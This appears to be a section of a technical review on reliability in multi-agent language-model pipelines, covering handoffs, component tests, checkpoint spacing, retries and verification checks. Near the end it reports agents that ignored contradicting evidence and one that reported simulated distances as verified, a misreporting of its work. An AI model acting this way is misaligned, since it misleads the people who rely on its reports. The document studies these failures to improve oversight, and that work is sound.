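Splitting a task can still help if a long context does more harm than the handoffs. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) compared the two effects using gpt-oss-20b on a ledger task. The model had to keep a running balance through deposits, fees, holds and reversals, some of which referred to earlier entries only by number. They compared a single agent with a chain in which a new agent took over after every five transactions, with a short note from the previous one. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong while its context was below 2,000 tokens and 71% once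 it exceeded 36,000.

| Transactions | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

Anchan and Sen estimated that each handoff lowered the chance of success by about 3.5%, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. At that rate, the 19 handoffs in a ledger of 100 transactions would alone cause about half the runs to fail. The single agent did even worse because it made so many errors late in the ledger.

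The notes worked well partly because the task fixed in advance what a later agent could need. Each note had to give the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions, and no entry referred back more than twelve steps. Whoever writes the extraction agent's instructions has no such list and would have to foresee that a footnote about the length of the financial year might matter.

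## Do component tests predict how the whole pipeline performs?

Testing agents one at a time takes fewer resources than testing a whole pipeline, and it makes it easier to see which agent is at fault. A team with a score for every agent might multiply the scores to forecast how the whole pipeline will perform. Two studies from 2026 compared such forecasts with actual results and reached opposite conclusions about their accuracy.

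### The null prediction

Suppose the extraction agent produces a correct table for 95% of companies. In separate tests on correct inputs, the analysis agent succeeds 90% of the time and the drafting agent 95%. Multiplying these rates gives the null prediction of 81%, the success rate the pipeline would have if each stage failed as often as in its own test and independently of the others.

To compare the prediction with reality, divide the actual failure rate by the predicted one:

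ratio = (1 − actual success rate) / (1 − product of component scores).

If the predicted failure rate is 19% but only 70% of the reports are correct, the ratio of actual to predicted failure rates is 30/19, or about 1.6. A ratio above 1 means that the component tests underestimated the failure rate. Because no pipeline can fail more than 100% of the time, the ratio can't exceed 5.3 when the predicted failure rate is 19%, or 1.7 when it is 60%. This makes it risky to compare the ratios of two pipelines with very different predictions.

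When a task requires every part to succeed, the whole can be expected to succeed less often than each part. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers in *Beyond the Leaderboard* and concluded that skill at subtasks does not reliably add up to success on the whole task. One of their examples is TravelPlanner, a test in which GPT-4 produced an acceptable itinerary only 0.6% of the time, although it satisfied individual constraints far more often. But if a plan had to meet ten constraints and had an independent 60% chance of meeting each, it would also meet all ten 0.6% of the time. Showing that combining the parts did extra harm therefore requires comparing the overall success rate with the product of the individual rates.

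### Chains that did better than predicted

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 19 models. Its tasks involve APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. In one task, a nightly download has failed because an access token expired. The agent must get a new token, fetch the current reading, and report its value and reference number. A program checks that the agent made the necessary calls and then checks each field of its answer.

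The benchmark has 467 tasks in 13 simulated environments, which Wan and colleagues call worlds. Of these tasks, 241 are single subtasks and 226 are chains of up to 20 subtasks. The team built each world one subtask at a time, starting each new subtask from the state left by a successful run of the previous one, so the same subtasks appear alone and in chains. Every model attempted every task five times.

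The models passed 92.9% of runs on single subtasks. Eleven worlds have a chain of 20 subtasks, and every model failed two of those chains on every run. On the other nine, the models passed 74.4% of runs, while multiplying the component scores predicts 41.4%. The models therefore failed 25.6% of runs on these nine chains, which is 0.44 times the predicted 58.6%.

Wan and colleagues calculated the product separately for each model and world before averaging, which avoids the error that Milletarì and Kundu warned about. Raising 92.9% to the twentieth power would have given 23%. Leaving out the two impossible chains raises the models' success rate but doesn't explain the result. With them included, the success rate on chains of 20 is 60.9%, while the average prediction for all eleven would be only 52% even if the product had predicted certain success on both.

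### Why the prediction was too low

Wan and colleagues propose two causes, one of which is selective grading. The program grades all of a subtask that is run alone, but in a chain it grades only the final answer, the final state, and the earlier steps on which the result depends. Few subtasks depend on one another, and the instruction states a single overall goal. Successful runs on the chains of 20 subtasks made a median of 14 tool calls, so at least half of them made fewer calls than there were subtasks. Multiplying the subtask success rates still counts 20 chances to fail in each of these runs.

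They call this a grading artifact, but real pipelines can have the same property. If the extraction agent miscopies a figure that no later stage uses, the report is still correct. A component test that counts this as a failure is stricter than the pipeline needs.

The other proposed cause is correlated competence, meaning that a model that copes with a world's early subtasks tends to cope with its later ones. The product is calculated separately for each model and world, so a model being good at a particular world can't explain the gap. That leaves correlation within a run. For example, an agent that has worked out how one API handles tokens doesn't have to work it out again. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains.

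The gap may also arise partly because a chain of 20 subtasks requires only one answer, while 20 separate subtasks require 20. Suppose an agent goes wrong 1% of the time in doing a subtask and 4% of the time in reporting the result. It then scores 95% on single subtasks, and multiplying that score across 20 subtasks predicts a 36% success rate. But a chain with 20 pieces of work and one report would succeed 79% of the time. GPT-5.5 had a gap of about this size. Its average score of 94.9% on single subtasks implies 35% for a chain of 20, but it scored 72.7%, even counting the two chains that no model passed.

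### Failures that belong to particular chains

Most of the failures were in reporting. On the nine chains, 219 of 855 runs failed, and in 169 of those (77%) the agent had done all the required work and only its answer was wrong. This looks like evidence that agents lose track of the task at the end of a long job.

However, 167 of the 169 came from two worlds, in which the models passed 4.2% and 17.9% of runs. In the other seven, they passed 92.5%, almost the same as on single subtasks. So hardly any chain has a pass rate near the average of 74.4%. The results for chains of ten have a similar pattern. Nine of the 19 models scored exactly 75.0%, which is what a model would score if it always passed the same nine of the twelve chains and never the other three.

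It isn't clear what went wrong in the two worlds. When nearly all models from several companies fail the same chain at the same point, the chain may be hard, or its instruction or grading may be flawed.

The same doubt applies to the 18 chains, across all lengths, that no model passed in 95 attempts each. To validate each subtask, Wan and colleagues required its grading program to reject an empty attempt, accept a reference solution, and reject a solution whose evidence they had deliberately corrupted. A separate model also had to solve each subtask in at least three of ten attempts. They then replayed a reference solution to each complete chain, and it passed, but no model attempted the complete chains until the evaluation.

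In all 18, the program checks intermediate steps that the shortened instruction for the chain doesn't mention. Wan and colleagues leave open whether this or the difficulty of the chains caused the failures. If the instruction was the cause, no test of a single subtask could have revealed the problem, because it arose only when someone condensed 20 requests into one. A few complete runs would have revealed it, since it ruined every run. The agents gave almost no warning. All 190 runs on the two impossible chains of 20 failed, and the agent never asked for clarification or reported that it was stuck.

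### The opposite result

*Planner-as-Router* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) reports more failures than the product predicts. The system it tests answers business questions from company databases. A planner splits each question into subtasks and assigns a small, medium or large model to each. The paper introduces the ratio of actual to predicted failure and calculates it for this mix of models and for a version that always uses the largest model.

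| Test | Actual success | Product of component scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, 2 subtasks | 84% | 84% | 1.0 |
| Wan and colleagues, 20 subtasks | 74.4% | 41.4% | 0.44 |
| Singh and colleagues, mixed models | 25.0% | 77.5% | 3.33 |
| Singh and colleagues, largest model only | 27.8% | 43.1% | 1.27 |

Singh and colleagues present these ratios as a preliminary observation. The component scores come from a pilot with 21 tasks. They also come from single-step tasks, while the actual success rates come from multi-step tasks whose parts may be harder. The two versions were also not tested on the same set of tasks.

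Another reason for caution is that nearly all the difference between 3.33 and 1.27 comes from the predictions, since the two versions succeeded about equally often. The prediction for the mixture is much higher than the one for the largest model alone, although the largest model should be at least as good at each part. The ceilings also differ, at 4.4 for the mixture and 1.8 for the largest model.

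The choice of component test matters a lot in the full benchmark of 54 tasks. Every version scored 0% on one type of multi-step task, with 79% of the failures at the first database query, yet the same versions got about half of the stand-alone queries of that kind right. Errors from an earlier stage can't explain failures at the first query, so the queries inside the longer tasks must have been harder or given to the agents in a less helpful form.

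Another type of task requires the system to reconcile two sources, for example by comparing the number of software licenses in one database with their actual users in another. The mixed version scored 25% and 50% on stand-alone queries to the two kinds of database. Multiplying these scores gives 12.5%, which is also the share of reconciliation tasks the system solved. That is only one task in eight, so the exact match is probably luck, but the system failed no more often than its component scores predict.

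Singh and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a sign that failures correlate along the chain and amplify one another. It more likely means that the stages did worse in the pipeline than in their own tests, because positive correlation normally makes the product too low, not too high.

### When a component improves and the whole gets worse

A component test can also measure the wrong thing. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) studied tools that shorten command output before a coding agent reads it. Developers of these tools usually judge them by how much text they remove. In paired tests on 103 tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of the output text, but the average bill rose by 6.8% (95% interval: 2.8% to 11.3%).

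Command output accounted for only 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of it could save at most about 1.3% of the total. About three quarters of the cost came from the agent's fixed instructions and tool definitions, which the tool couldn't shorten. Agents given the shortened output also averaged slightly more turns (4.69 instead of 4.46), perhaps because they had to search again for what the tool had removed. Each extra turn adds to the cost because the agent resends the earlier conversation to the model. Across tasks, the amount of text removed barely predicted the change in cost (the correlation was 0.15, with an interval that includes zero).

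The tool also caused an error that no test of the tool alone would have shown. Agents sometimes sent search results to another program that counted the lines. The tool had replaced the raw results with a ranked summary, so the count was wrong, and no error message appeared. Both programs worked as intended. Weinberger and Hozez solved the problem by turning off the ranking whenever another program would read the output.

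### The 17.2-fold amplification

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs. The revised version covers nine models and six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. It reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator. This much-quoted result seems to offer a general factor by which errors grow when agents work together.

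The figure of 17.2 is for independent agents working on the same task in parallel, not for a pipeline. A final step joins their answers without comparing them, so no agent builds on another's result.

Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2 is a trace-level measure, which uses the text in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't count wrong answers. Their task-level measure, the failure rate of a group of agents divided by that of a single agent, is about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and single agents on 46.6%, so the failure rate rose from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor of 1.18. It couldn't have risen 17-fold, because even doubling 53.4% would exceed 100%. It is also hard to say what a coordination failure would be among agents that never communicate, and the team found none in this design when it classified errors.

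Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to see which design properties predict success. Amplification had a coefficient of 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.074 and a *p*-value of 0.658. The estimate also has the wrong sign, since a positive value means more amplification goes with more success.

This doesn't prove that errors are harmless, because the regression included only five different amplification values, one per design, reused for every benchmark. A design's overhead, efficiency and message rate change along with its amplification, and five designs are too few to separate their effects. Kim and colleagues suggest that efficiency and overhead explain the differences better, but neither is significant by itself either.

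One combined term did reach significance (*p* = 0.022). Designs with high amplification did relatively worse where a single agent already did well. The result remained significant after an adjustment for the small number of benchmarks, but not after the team's correction for testing 19 coefficients at once.

The full formula predicts better for cases similar to those it was fitted on. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held out from the fitting. For each of three newer models on a web-browsing benchmark, it predicted that a hybrid of coordination and direct messages would be best, but another design did better each time.

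### What one run per task conceals

Average scores don't show whether two stages fail on the same jobs. A team that tests both stages on the same jobs can measure the share that both pass. This share is a better forecast than the product of the averages because it accounts for jobs that are hard for both stages.

Repeated runs show how much of a score depends on luck. In the Princeton University study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 research questions from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, excluding airline tasks with known errors. They measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the share of runs on a task that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four runs agree, and 0.04 if three do.

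Consistency was low for every model, even with the adjustable randomness turned off where possible. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. According to the 2026 conference version, an earlier draft calculated consistency incorrectly, so it is safer not to reuse the draft's figures.

The models that Wan and colleagues tested were more consistent, though some were much more consistent than others. Every model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but the share of tasks passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. The strongest models' five-out-of-five scores were only 2 to 4 percentage points below their average scores, while GPT-5.4-mini's was 26 points below. Teams therefore have to measure consistency on their own tasks.

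Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Many models became less accurate, although most coped well with simulated tool failures. In a pipeline, an upstream agent writes the input and may word it differently on every run. A component test with one fixed wording can't detect sensitivity to these changes. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, a summary by the same research group, recommends running each task several times and deliberately varying the conditions.

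### When is the product too high, and when is it too low?

The product of the component pass rates underestimates the pipeline's success rate if the component tests are stricter than the pipeline requires. This happens when later stages ignore or repair some errors, or when every test includes a step, such as writing up an answer, that the pipeline does only once. The product is also too low if the stages tend to fail on the same jobs.

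Component tests overestimate the whole pipeline's performance if the stages face harder conditions in the pipeline than in their tests. Their inputs may be wrong, incomplete or oddly worded, handoffs may lose information, and the same steps can be harder inside a longer task. Faults in how the stages are put together, such as an instruction that omits a requirement, also make the pipeline perform worse than the tests predict.

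These influences can cancel out, so a ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the component tests were realistic. For chains of two subtasks, Wan and colleagues' prediction was almost exactly right on average but far too high for some worlds and far too low for others.

### Better tests

In the opening example, the product predicted 81% and the pipeline managed about 70%. Three tests can show where the difference arose.

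In the component test, the three stages scored 95%, 90% and 95% on correct inputs. Next, the team runs each stage on real outputs from the stage before. It saves the tables that the extraction agent produced, has someone mark them right or wrong, and gives them to the analysis agent. Suppose the analysis agent succeeds on only 78% of the tables marked right, compared with 90% in the component test. The figures in these tables may be correct, but some tables lack a footnote that the analysis needs. If wrong tables always lead to wrong reports, the pipeline's success rate is 0.95 × 0.78 × 0.95, or 70.4%, which accounts for the shortfall.

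In the last test, a substitution test, the team replaces one stage's output with a correct and complete one, runs the remaining stages, and measures how much the final result improves.

| Outputs replaced with correct ones | Correct reports | Additional gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | |
| Extraction | 85.5% | 15.1 points |
| Extraction and analysis | 95.0% | 9.5 points |

Based on the component scores, the team would have worked on the analysis agent, which scored lowest. The substitution test shows that better tables would help more, even though the extraction agent got only 5% of them wrong in its component test.

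It is best to start at the front of the pipeline and replace one more output each time. Replacing only the analysis would also raise the success rate to 95%, because the drafting agent receives only the analysis, but the extraction agent's omissions would then be blamed on the analysis agent.

Published tests of this kind are rare. Weinberger and Hozez came close in a small experiment that gave a model one attempt to write a fix for each of 29 programming tasks. When they added exact excerpts from the files known to be relevant, as a perfect search stage would have done, the number of solved tasks rose from one to five. Better search would therefore help, but 24 tasks remained unsolved, so most of the difficulty probably lay elsewhere. The excerpts were added to the original material instead of replacing it, which tripled the amount of text, so the experiment wasn't a pure substitution.

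A substitution test needs a control because agents' results vary between runs. Suppose a team collects 100 failed jobs, each with a 30% chance of succeeding on another try. Rerunning them without changing anything would appear to fix about 30. The team should therefore also rerun the unchanged pipeline on the same jobs and compare the results with those from the substitution test.

The correct outputs can also be better than any real agent would produce. If an expert writes a well-organized table, the later stages may benefit from its clarity as well as its accuracy. Correcting only the errors and omissions in the extraction agent's own table gives a more realistic estimate.

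The main drawback is how much of the expert's time this takes. Suppose a team tests 200 jobs, and the replacement turns 30 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. The gain is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6. If a similar share of jobs changed outcome, measuring a gain to within 2 points would take nearly 2,000 jobs.

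## How much do checkpoints help, and where should they go?

Tests before deployment show which stages fail, but some failures will still happen in use. A checkpoint is a point in a run where a program, a model or a person tests intermediate work before passing it on. Work can also restart from that point. A checkpoint's value depends on how often the preceding stage is wrong, how often the check accepts wrong work (a false acceptance) and how often it rejects correct work (a false alarm).

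### What a check with retries leaves behind

Suppose a stage gets 5% of its results wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong results but also rejects 5% of the right ones, and the stage tries again after every rejection. Out of 1,000 attempts, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The check accepts about 902 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, so 1.1% of accepted results are wrong. A pipeline of ten such stages succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 60% without checks. Each stage needs an average of about 1.1 attempts and as many checks, so the retries themselves add little work.

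Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the general rule. If a stage has error rate ε, and its check has false acceptance rate *a* and false alarm rate *r*, the error rate among accepted results is

ε*a* / (ε*a* + (1 − ε)(1 − *r*)).

The check multiplies the odds of an error by *a*/(1 − *r*), which is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, in the example. Strictness alone therefore doesn't reduce the error rate. A check that rejects half of the right results and half of the wrong ones doubles the work and leaves the error rate at 5%.

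Requiring two such checks to agree would cut the error rate among accepted results to 0.23% and raise the success rate of ten stages to 98%, but only if the two checks err independently. If both accept the same wrong results, the error rate stays at about 1.1% and the second check only adds false alarms. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, Zhao and colleagues found that the model's acceptance rate depended on the kind of answer it was checking, and differed between its own natural mistakes and artificially corrupted answers. A team that tests a check with planted errors may therefore misjudge how many real errors it catches.

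### The floor under the error rate

A retry happens only after a rejection, so it can't correct a wrong result that the check has accepted. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out what this means for long chains. More retries reduce the number of jobs that run out of attempts. In the example, 8.75% of jobs fail the check on the first attempt and only 0.07% fail it three times in a row. But 1.1% of accepted results are wrong however many attempts the stage is allowed, so a chain of ten such stages can't be right more than 90% of the time.

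To guarantee that *N* steps are all right with probability 1 − δ, the error rate among accepted results must be below

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/*N*).

For ten stages and a target of 95%, the product rule limits errors to 0.51% per stage. To meet that limit, the check in the example would have to catch 91% of errors instead of 80%. For 100 stages, the limit is 0.05%, and the check would have to catch 99.1%.

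Running out of attempts is a much easier problem to fix than accepting wrong results. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical chain of 100 steps in which the check rejects half of all attempts and 0.02% of accepted results are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the whole chain succeeds at least 95.6% of the time. That limit allows 1,200 attempts in total, but the chain uses fewer than 200 on average because most steps pass early. A chain of 1,000 steps would need to allow only three or four more attempts per step to be about as safe from running out, but its error rate among accepted results would have to be ten times lower.

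The guarantee covers the worst case, in which no later step repairs an error. A pipeline that repairs some of its errors can exceed the limit, as in the three-state recovery model. The mathematics experiments in the same paper don't test the guarantee, because they used pairs of unrelated problems in which a wrong first answer need not affect the second.

### When retries repeat the same mistake

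So far, each retry has been independent of earlier attempts, with the same chance of being right as the first. Suppose instead that the stage always gets the same 5% of jobs wrong and the other 95% right, while the check still judges each attempt independently. The error rate on first attempts is unchanged, but retries now do harm.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted results that are wrong, fresh draws | Accepted results that are wrong, repeated mistakes |
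|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| No limit | 1.1% | 5.0% |

If a stage repeats the same wrong answer, each retry gives that answer another 20% chance of passing the check. With no limit on retries, the answer always passes eventually, and the ten-stage pipeline's success rate falls back to 60%. If the check also repeats its verdict every time, retries have no effect because rejected jobs stay rejected.

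When a stage repeats its mistakes, 93% of the jobs that fail the check twice are ones it will never get right. After a second failure, it makes more sense to change something than to try again. For example, the pipeline could use another model, show the stage the original problem, or ask a person.

Real retries fall between the two cases. Liu and colleagues gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each arithmetic problem. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 14% of problems that involved multiplying six-digit numbers in base 7 on the first attempt. If each attempt had an independent 14% chance of solving any given problem, the model would have solved over 99% of them within 32 attempts, but it solved 84%. A smaller version went from 8% to 98% on three-digit addition in base 7, but solved no multiplication problems of seven or more digits in any of its attempts. These figures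 count a problem as solved if any answer was right, so they show what a perfect check could achieve.

Zhao and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply from one point in a calculation to another, and a single average rate described repeated attempts poorly. A team can see how its own stage behaves by rerunning failed jobs and comparing their success rate with that of new jobs.

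### How far apart should checks be?

Checking every step is expensive, but checking only at the end can waste a lot of work. Suppose an error stays hidden until a check, and a failed check sends the agent back to the last checkpoint. Let *e* be the chance of error per step, *k* the number of steps between checks, and *c* the cost of a check, measured in steps. Each segment costs *k* + *c* and passes with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, so the average cost per useful step is

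(1 + *c*/*k*) × (1 − *e*)^(−*k*).

When *e* is small, this is roughly 1 + *c*/*k* + *ek*, plus a small term that doesn't depend on *k*. The term *c*/*k* is the work spent on checking, which falls as checks get further apart, and *ek* is the repeated work, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives *k* = √(*c*/*e*). If a check takes as much work as four steps and 1% of steps go wrong, the best interval is √400 = 20 steps.

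| Steps between checks | Cost per useful step |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 1.47 |
| 40 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2.84 |

Zhao and colleagues' exact formula gives an interval of 18 steps, but the difference in total work is negligible. A 100-step job takes the equivalent of 147 steps with a check every 20, and 284 with a single check at the end. Any interval from 10 to 40 steps takes at most 12% more work than the best one, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough.

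The square root comes from work on large computers, which save their state regularly so that a crash doesn't destroy everything. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a simple derivation of J. W. Young's formula of 1974, in which the best interval is

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

With the same numbers (a save that takes four steps and a failure every 100 steps), this gives 28 steps instead of 20. A crash is noticed immediately, so it destroys only half an interval's work on average. After a hidden error, the agent continues to the next check and then has to repeat the whole interval. This difference accounts for the factor of 2. A later formula by Daly also includes the time to reload the saved state, which changes the result little when failures are rare.

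Hidden errors cause another problem. If an error is discovered only some time after it happened, the last saved state may already contain it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyzes this problem for supercomputers. One remedy is to keep several older states, although the error may be older than all of them. Another is to run a check just before saving, so that the last state saved after a check is always sound if the check is reliable. When a check takes longer than a save, it can be better to save several times between checks. This is usually the case for agents, since copying some files and a conversation is much quicker than reviewing them.

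### What the spacing formula leaves out

The formula assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check catches 80% of wrong segments and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones, and that each retry is independent. A 100-step job with a 1% error rate per step succeeds 37% of the time without checks. Checking after every step raises this to 81%, checking every 20 steps to 80%, and checking only at the end to 73%. Spacing mainly affects how much checking and rerunning the job needs, while the remaining failure rate depends mostly on how many errors the check misses. Long segments may be harder to check than short ones, which would favor closer spacing.

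Assuming that every check takes the same amount of time is another simplification, because reviewing 20 steps usually takes longer than reviewing five. If checking time were strictly proportional to the number of steps reviewed, it would be best to check every step, because waiting would save nothing. If a check instead takes as long as two steps of work, plus half a step for each step reviewed, the best interval at a 1% error rate is about 11 steps.

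The error rate may also change during a run. In the arithmetic experiments on longer problems, errors were more likely in later steps than in early ones. If the rate rises from 1% to 4%, the best checkpoint interval falls from 20 steps to 10.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations, each of which multiplied a long number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong. When the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls, the intervals that used the fewest calls, of those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula had predicted. In a further test on 100 new chains, a rule fixed in advance set a check every four steps. Only one chain failed, and the test used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain. On a separate set without checks, 51 of 100 chains succeeded.

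The program that checked each segment computed the correct result itself from the known constants, and the reported costs didn't include that work. This setup is a good test of the spacing rule, but a team with such a program wouldn't need the model. The results provide little evidence about how to space checkpoints when the check itself can be wrong.

Pipelines can also combine checks that take little work with checks that take more. Zhao and colleagues calculate an example with 1,020 steps and an error rate of 5%. The lighter check takes a fifth as much work as a step, misses 1% of errors and rejects 5% of correct results, while a perfect check takes as much work as two steps.

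| Policy | Cost per useful step |
|---|---|
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 |
| One cheap check on every step, perfect check every 51 | 1.41 |

The cheap check removes most errors before they waste any work, so the expensive one rarely has to send the agent back.

### Finding the stages that need a check

Even spacing makes sense when all the steps are alike, but the stages of a pipeline do different jobs. *Sherlock*, a system from Microsoft and the University of Texas, finds where checks matter by deliberately causing faults. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran each of over 100 workflows normally, then damaged one stage, reran everything after it and measured how much the final accuracy fell. They used three types of fault, weighted by how often similar faults had occurred in an earlier study of multi-agent systems: a changed instruction (29%),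 missing context (19%) and a wrong output (53%).

Faults in the last stage did the most damage, since no later stage could correct them. Faults in the first stage were the next most damaging, because a misunderstood instruction affected everything that followed. Middle stages mattered least, although those that combined several inputs were more vulnerable than those with one. The number of later stages that used a stage's output made little difference. *Sherlock* therefore checks the last stage first, then the first stage, then the middle stages in order of how many inputs they combine, until the budget for checks runs out. With the same budget, this order gave higher accuracy than placing checks evenly or at random.

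This procedure is the reverse of the substitution test, which replaces an output with a correct one. Nobody needs to prepare correct outputs for every stage, but the procedure measures only how much damage a fault does if it happens, not how often the stage fails. A stage whose failure would ruin the report but happens once in 10,000 runs needs a check less than one that does half the damage and fails once in 20. To decide where a check is worth adding, a team has to multiply the damage by the stage's own failure rate and by the share of its errors that the check would catch.

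### Choosing a check and working while it runs

*Sherlock* chooses among five kinds of check for each stage: the same model criticizes and revises its own output, a larger model supplies the criticism, the system takes the most common of several answers, a judge model compares answers, or several models debate. Ro and colleagues scored each kind by its measured gain in accuracy minus its cost, with the cost multiplied by a weight that the user can set. They then trained a small model to read the text of the task and pick the kind with the best score.

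Choosing well matters because, in the worst cases, a single check multiplied the price of a model call by 53 and the time it took by 29. More expensive checks weren't always better, and some lowered accuracy. On tasks that required tools, an unchecked model was right 65.8% of the time. When a judge model combined several attempts into a new answer, accuracy fell to 39.7%, partly because its answers tended not to follow the required format. When the judge only picked one of the attempts, accuracy was 71.4%.

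Checks also take time, so *Sherlock* starts the next stages immediately, using the unchecked output. If the check leaves that output essentially unchanged, the work continues. Otherwise, *Sherlock* discards the work that depended on the old output and restarts from the corrected one. This helps because on most kinds of task, most checks left 60% to 80% or more of outputs unchanged. The expected waste is the probability of a change times the cost of the work done in the meantime. If 30% of checks change something and that work costs 10 cents, working ahead wastes 3 cents on average.

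A program must also decide whether a revised output really differs from the original. For ordinary text and tool use, *Sherlock* compares the wording. None of the quick comparisons that Ro and colleagues tried worked reliably for code and mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. *Sherlock* therefore discards all work that depends on a code or mathematics output whenever that output is revised.

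Across three benchmarks, *Sherlock* raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over the same workflows without checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of AFlow, which searches for a good workflow by repeated trials. Working ahead instead of waiting for each check delivered the final checked result 22%, 31% and 49% sooner on the three benchmarks. Most stages ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was already old at the time. A stronger model would leave fewer errors to catch, so the gain in accuracy could be smaller.

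Working ahead of a checkpoint is safe only if the system can discard the work. An agent can redraft a report that it based on unchecked figures, but it can't take the report back after emailing it to clients.

### Well-formed but wrong

A format check takes almost no time, while a person may need longer to review some work than the agent needed to do it. At an error rate of 1%, a check that takes a hundredth as long as a step would go after every step under the spacing formula, and one that takes as long as 100 steps would go after about every 62 steps. But this comparison assumes that both checks find the same errors.

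*Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) shows how little a format check can reveal. It used 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies. Each case had one version with complete evidence and three with damaged evidence: one lost details in a summary, one had pieces missing, and one had conflicting information added. The model GLM-5.2 decided each case, audited its decision, and then handled any problem in an escalation stage. A program checked whether each output was valid JSON (a standard data format) with all the required fields.

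| Evidence | Decisions in the right format | Decisions counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51% | 51% |
| Summarized | 85% | 0% |
| Pieces missing | 58% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 0% |

Damaged evidence made the output more likely to pass the format check. The same happened in the audit and escalation stages, although the increases were small enough to be chance when pieces of evidence were missing. Rahman suggests that a shorter or simpler case may have been easier to fit into the format. A team that monitored only format errors would have concluded that the pipeline had improved.

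Rahman counted an output as successful if it had the right format and the model had marked it as valid. The model marked every correctly formatted output as valid when the evidence was complete but never did so when the evidence was damaged, which explains the zeros. They may show that the model correctly recognized bad evidence, and they don't show that it made bad decisions. If it did recognize the bad evidence, a program could have stopped the pipeline by reading the validity field.

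In the later stages, the audit reported damaged evidence in all 141 of its readable outputs for damaged cases, but none of the 112 readable escalation outputs reported a recovery. Rahman points out that a stage may detect a problem without having the evidence or authority to solve it. If a summary has lost details, the escalation stage needs the original documents, just as the inspector needed the original problem.

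### Which controls would have reached real failures?

Wang and colleagues examined the same question in 95 failed runs that a language model had annotated. Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of these errors, and invented facts or results for 26%. In 59% of the 88 runs that people had already labeled, the model placed the error's origin within one step of the mistake those people considered decisive. Where the two differed, the model usually chose an earlier step, often because the plan already contained the wrong assumption.

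In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued anyway. One agent assigned to verify distances to nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

The annotator also judged which controls could have detected each error and reached the part of the system that contained it. The table shows eight of the eleven types.

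| Control | Could have reached | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% of runs | 11 runs |
| Goal and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Testing beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a stalled run | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Executable tests | 21% | 8 |
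| Saving and restoring the agent's state | 1% | 0 |

Executable tests reached few of these failures because many of the tasks were research questions, which have no equivalent of a program that must run. The result is therefore a poor guide to their value in programming. The high figure for judges is an upper estimate because it counts failures where a judge could have seen the evidence, even if it would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The runs already contained verifiers that approved wrong work. Nobody reran the failed jobs with any of these controls. The annotator was also a language model, which might make it too optimistic about what a judge model can do.

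The controls in the table that take fewer resources are worth trying first. Requiring agents to store a source with every fact would have been the most direct remedy in 20 runs, most of which involved invented facts. In the financial report, the extraction agent could be required to give a page number for every figure, and a program could check whether the figure appears on that page. This would catch an invented number, but not one from the wrong year.

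Some failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs from one collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Such an answer would pass a format check, so the software should also record whether the run ended normally.

### What a restart can't repair

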